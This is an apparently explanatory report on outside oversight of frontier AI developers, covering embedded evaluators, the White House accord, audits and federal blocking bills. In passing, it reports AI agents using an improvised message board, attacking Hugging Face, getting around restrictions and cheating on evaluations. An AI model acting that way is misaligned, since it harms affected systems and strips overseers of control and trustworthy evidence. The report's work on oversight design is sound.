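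| Assumption | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | H must exceed C by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.5 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Reviewer catches 90% of unacceptable models | 4.5 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Reviewer catches 40% of them | 2 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer wrongly flags 2% of acceptable models | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer wrongly flags 30% of them | 3.5 | 28.5 | 8.1 |
| Only 1 model in 100 is unacceptable | 0.7 | 9.9 | 14.1 |
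| 20 models in 100 are unacceptable | 14 | 8 | 0.6 |

Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching every dangerous model. A reviewer who caught all five but still wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would lower the factor only to 1.9. Cutting the false alarm rate to 5%, without catching any more dangerous models, would lower it to about 1.4.

The example also gives a rough size for several of the objections. If three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway because people could use a similar foreign model, each dangerous model would have to threaten about 11 times as much harm as a wrong block, up from 2.7 times, for blocking to be worthwhile. If instead all 100 models had to wait for review, and each wait did one-twentieth as much harm as a wrong block, the factor would be about 4.1. Approval lowers the chance that a model is unacceptable from 5% to 1.7%, but if false assurance led people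 to trust approved models so much that each unacceptable one the review missed did twice the damage, the factor would be about 4.8.

A veto could also work better than the basic example suggests. If developers expected a review and repaired two of the five dangerous models before submitting them, the system as a whole would be worthwhile once H exceeded about 2.4 times C, not counting the cost of the repairs. Short, reversible blocks would also help, because wrongly delaying a product for two weeks usually does less damage than wrongly cancelling it.

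A regulator could measure some of these numbers before it had the power to block releases. It could give reviewers some ordinary models and some with planted faults, then count how many faults the reviewers caught and how many ordinary models they flagged. It would be much harder to learn how many real models are unacceptable or how much harm each block prevents, because nobody can observe what a blocked model would have done after release.

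## What would the current proposals let an outsider do?

Most current proposals would let outsiders see more of a developer's work and say more about it in public, but the developer would still decide whether to release its models. A few would let a federal agency stop a release. Congress has passed none of them, and in early December 2026, a month after the elections, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what could pass. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

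### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors that work inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's commitment as ongoing.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

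The last exclusion matters most for safety work, because a model's design can affect how well anyone can monitor it. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question depends on them. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

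METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that both agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. None of the announced terms lets METR delay a release, so the most it can threaten is to go public.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is on the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators on the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle level get more information and have publication rights similar to METR's. Readers therefore need to know whether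 an "independent evaluator" can publish a damaging finding without the company's permission.

#### The first report

METR published its first results under these terms three weeks later. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

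According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help competing developers move faster. That category is reasonable and covers only one kind of harm, but even a rule that narrow can remove most of a report about the subject it covers. METR was studying how Anthropic does research faster, which is what a rival would want to know.

METR partly made up for the redactions by including in its report a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. This is an improvement on METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

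Readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders can't check METR's conclusion without seeing what was redacted.

The terms could easily have been more restrictive. In the week of the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR had asked developers the day before for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

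#### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and a company can prefer people it expects to be reasonable without doing anything improper.

Money makes this harder. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together, that would average at least $400 million a year, about 40 times what the Associated Press says CAISI receives. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and check whether models behave as intended. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI,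 so it benefits when they have confidence in the technology. This is a good reason to want METR or a similar group to examine the same models, even though it doesn't make Accenture's tests wrong.

Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation has no standards yet for access or reporting and no settled source of funding. It compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator and has a legal right to be there, whereas Anthropic invited METR in.

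OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable terms. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in the summer, but that investigation came before Altman's pledge and concerned one incident. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have expressed general support for embedded evaluators, which does not commit them to hosting any.

### What a stronger embedded assessment would look like

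Charnock and colleagues have written the most detailed design for these arrangements. They concentrate on developers' internal use of AI, which a test before release often misses, and recommend that evaluators cover at least three things:

- whether monitoring systems see what AI agents are doing, flag harmful behaviour reliably and pass the flags to someone who reviews them
- what the company's restrictions prevent agents from doing, and whether agents can get around them
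- whether models deceive people or cheat on their tasks at any point from training onwards, and whether current methods of preventing this will work on stronger models

Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work. They could also ask for anything else they needed, which matters because outsiders often don't know what to ask for until they have seen something odd. A developer that refused a request would have to give its reasons.

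OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how this might help. Staff had noticed agents using an improvised message board in May, two months before the attack. An evaluator who could read the logs and talk to those employees might have learned about the board in time to ask whether it was dangerous, but one who could only test the model through an API could not have found out.

The design calls for continuous assessment, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or a major change. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, including any recommendations the company had not acted on. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings it disliked. The evaluators would say whether the removed material was important to their conclusions.

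If an evaluator objects, a named senior employee would be accountable for reviewing the objection, and the company would publish a plan showing which recommendations it accepted. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples.

A direct report from an evaluator inside the company could matter a great deal at OpenAI. The committee there can halt a release, but its members work part-time and have no testers of their own, so the report would give them evidence that management had not selected. Anthropic's trustees could do less with the same report, because the company needs their approval only when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk.

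Charnock and colleagues want particularly serious concerns to eventually go to a government body if the company's own procedures fail. In June, officials took up a finding by Amazon's researchers, which led to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models. A formal route would at least make clear who receives such a finding and what they should do with it.

Companies have understandable reasons to resist hosting on-site evaluators. Evaluators will come across trade secrets by accident, and a court could order them to hand over embarrassing material. Supervision, background checks, limits on what evaluators take away and waiting periods before they join a rival would deal with much of the trade secret problem. Court orders are harder to deal with, because clear procedures can establish how to respond to one but can't cancel it. Hosting evaluators also takes staff time away from other work, possibly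 including safety.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence spreads outside checking to more companies but asks less of each one. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft did not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control:

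1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

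Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a narrower question than whether a model is safe enough to release. If a company intends its monitor to catch half of all attempts to misuse a model, and the monitor does so, the auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even if half is far too few.

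Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the four commitments do not include publishing them.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

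| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The order of these dates is a little odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor will presumably use. This could be useful if the auditor helps improve the standards. But the board committee may hold its first review on the day the standards are due, with little or nothing to review.

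The accord might change most at Meta and xAI, which had not described any independent body that oversees releases. A board committee that receives an outsider's report would be new there. At Meta, its members would still be in a weak position because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors. OpenAI already has a committee with a stronger power than the accord requires.

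If a committee objects to a release, the accord commits the company to fixing the problem but does not specify when, so the company could launch first and fix it later without clearly breaking its promise. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face an FTC case for deception, but one that openly missed a deadline would mainly face embarrassment and White House displeasure. Some companies may take that displeasure seriously, given what happened to Anthropic in June.

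The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. An auditor would then be compulsory, but under the accord's terms it still could not stop a release.

### How much can an auditor vouch for?

A company that promises to hire an auditor can keep that promise with either a short review of documents the company selected or months of investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart. The levels describe how confident people should be in an audit's conclusions. A higher level does not mean the company is safer, because a thorough audit can find that a company is doing badly.

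| Level | What it involves | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine a particular system | The best practice in January 2026; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
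| 3 | Auditors take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic has some features of the second level, because its staff can look at internal systems themselves. The November report shows that deep access does not automatically help the public. METR may have good reason to be quite confident in its conclusion, but nobody else can read the evidence for it.

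Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public could get a shorter or redacted version. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. If an auditor tested a model in March and the company connected it to new tools in April, customers should not be able to treat the March findings as current.

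The proposal would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and developers. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would address the problem of companies shopping for a friendly auditor, which the White House accord leaves open.

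People from organisations that already test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, helped write the paper, and their field would probably grow under these proposals. But they openly acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reach the level that would protect the public from a dishonest company.

### Audits that the law requires

Illinois will be the first state to require audits of frontier developers by law. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks. The section quoted by Charnock and colleagues also requires the developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks.

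The developer hires the Illinois auditor, as under the accord, but cannot legally go without one. The law requires a company to follow its own published framework, so an auditor could find that the company had released a model it had promised to hold back. That would give the state evidence it might otherwise never get. But the company could still pass the audit if its framework allowed a risky release. An annual audit would also usually come after the release, so it could influence the company's next release more easily than the one that violated the framework.

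AB 1405, a California bill that the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, deals with the auditors instead. It would require AI auditors to enrol in a public register run by a state agency, and people could report an auditor's misconduct there. A register can make it harder for a careless auditor to move from one client to the next unnoticed. It does not by itself oblige a developer to hire an auditor or give the auditor any say over a release.

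In Europe, companies that signed the code of practice for general-purpose models have committed to having adequately qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. These evaluators can't block a launch, but the European Commission can restrict a model, so an unfavorable evaluation could reach an authority with the power to act on it.

### The federal bills and plans

OpenAI's proposal of early June 2026 would give outsiders less power than any of the other main federal plans. The developer would still decide whether to deploy a model, even if the evaluator objected.

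The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material the department requested, which could include code, training data and the model's weights. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

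The bill, which Congress has not passed, would give the government a strong right to inspect models but less power over their release than the ban suggests. It sets no score that a model has to reach, so a developer that cooperated fully could still deploy a model that did alarmingly well on every test of dangerous abilities. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within about a year, and Congress could then decide whether to add a pass mark.

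Third Way's plan would, at least in principle, set a standard that a model must meet before release. This would be a full veto, because the developer would have to wait for the result of an independent evaluation. Third Way is a think tank, so Congress would first have to turn the plan into a bill.

The Center for American Progress, by contrast, wants Congress to control the power that the administration used against Anthropic in June. Under its plan, developers could still release new models without waiting for approval, so in ordinary cases they would have more freedom than under Third Way's plan.

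Anthropic's framework falls between these two because it would let an agency stop a release, but only on listed grounds. The draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October reportedly required an "imminent" risk. If lawmakers read that word strictly, it could exclude a model that would help someone build a weapon over the following year.

### What a blocking power would have to settle

Two laws described as letting an agency "block unsafe models" could have opposite effects on the same release. The table compares the more powerful proposals on the main questions. Michelle De Mooy's answers are about the government's existing voluntary review, but lawmakers could use them in a compulsory one.

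| Question | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's framework | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer also passes a revenue or research-spending threshold | Third Way: each new frontier model |
| What would justify a block? | The developer did not take part or hand over material | Missing reports, an unsuitable or obstructed evaluator, or a significant risk of catastrophe | Third Way: a failed evaluation |
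| How long would it last? | Until the developer complied | Until the developer fixed the problem | Third Way: a limited time where possible. Center for American Progress: temporarily |
| What happens when time runs out? | The bill sets no deadline for a safety verdict | An emergency restriction could end unless a court upheld it | De Mooy: the company may release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop it and explains why |
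| Who hears an appeal? | The ordinary courts | The courts, possibly before the block begins | Center for American Progress: the courts, and possibly Congress. De Mooy: a different government authority |
| What does the public learn? | Tests can be classified; recommendations go to Congress | The developer's reports and the independent evaluation | Center for American Progress: that a restriction exists. De Mooy: reasons without secret details, and yearly figures |
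| Does internal deployment count? | The ban applies when a model leaves the developer's custody | An agency could hold back future releases until the developer corrected a violation | Embedded evaluators can examine internal use but cannot stop it |

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply because the company knows in advance whether its model will exceed it. But it misses smaller models with one very dangerous skill, which was Newsom's objection to California's SB 1047. A threshold based on abilities would catch those models, though someone would have to test a model to learn whether the law covered it.

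A workable law would need to define which model updates restart a review, and let someone other than the developer check whether an update qualifies. If every update restarted a 30-day review, a company that updates its model every month would never finish one. If no update did, the company could get a weak version approved and then improve it considerably.

The burden of proof could decide many cases by itself. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. If a law set a limit of 100 hours, these estimates would not prove that the model was over or under it. The company could therefore release the model if the agency had to prove it was over the limit, but not if the company had to prove it was under.

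It therefore makes sense to treat missing evidence differently from ambiguous evidence. A company can usually supply missing evidence by giving evaluators more time or access, so an agency could reasonably hold the release until it does. When the evidence is ambiguous, it may not be possible for anyone to settle the question soon, and the law has to determine who bears the risk in the meantime.

A review deadline works only if the law also says when the review period starts. If a 30-day period starts when a company announces its plans, the company could take three weeks to supply the model and leave the agency nine days to test it. Starting the period when evaluators have working access removes the incentive to delay. The law would then need to limit how often the agency could declare the access inadequate, or the agency could postpone the start indefinitely.

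Appeals also have to be quick. OpenAI replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within seven weeks, so a ruling that took a year could come after the model was obsolete. In June, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the only known lawsuit began, and no judge ruled. A court that could examine secret evidence in private and decide within a few weeks would help both a wrongly blocked company and an agency with a good case. The law would also have to specify whether customers can appeal, since an American business that loses access to a model may care more about the outcome than a developer that wants to stay on good terms with officials.

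Publishing the reason for a block is difficult when the details are dangerous. Officials shouldn't publish a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, for example, before the company has fixed them. They could name the kind of danger and the legal ground immediately, then release the details after the fix. METR's practice of stating whether redactions affected its conclusions would also suit a regulator, because it lets readers see how much they are taking on trust.

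Rules on internal deployment are the hardest to write. A ban on internal use until an agency approves it would cover the period in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the agency would have to understand work that changes daily, and developers need to run a model to test it. A law could instead restrict only riskier uses, such as giving a model unsupervised control of other systems or letting it direct the training of its successor. Officials outside the company would rarely see a violation. Evaluators embedded in the company might, if the law protected their access and specified whom they should contact.
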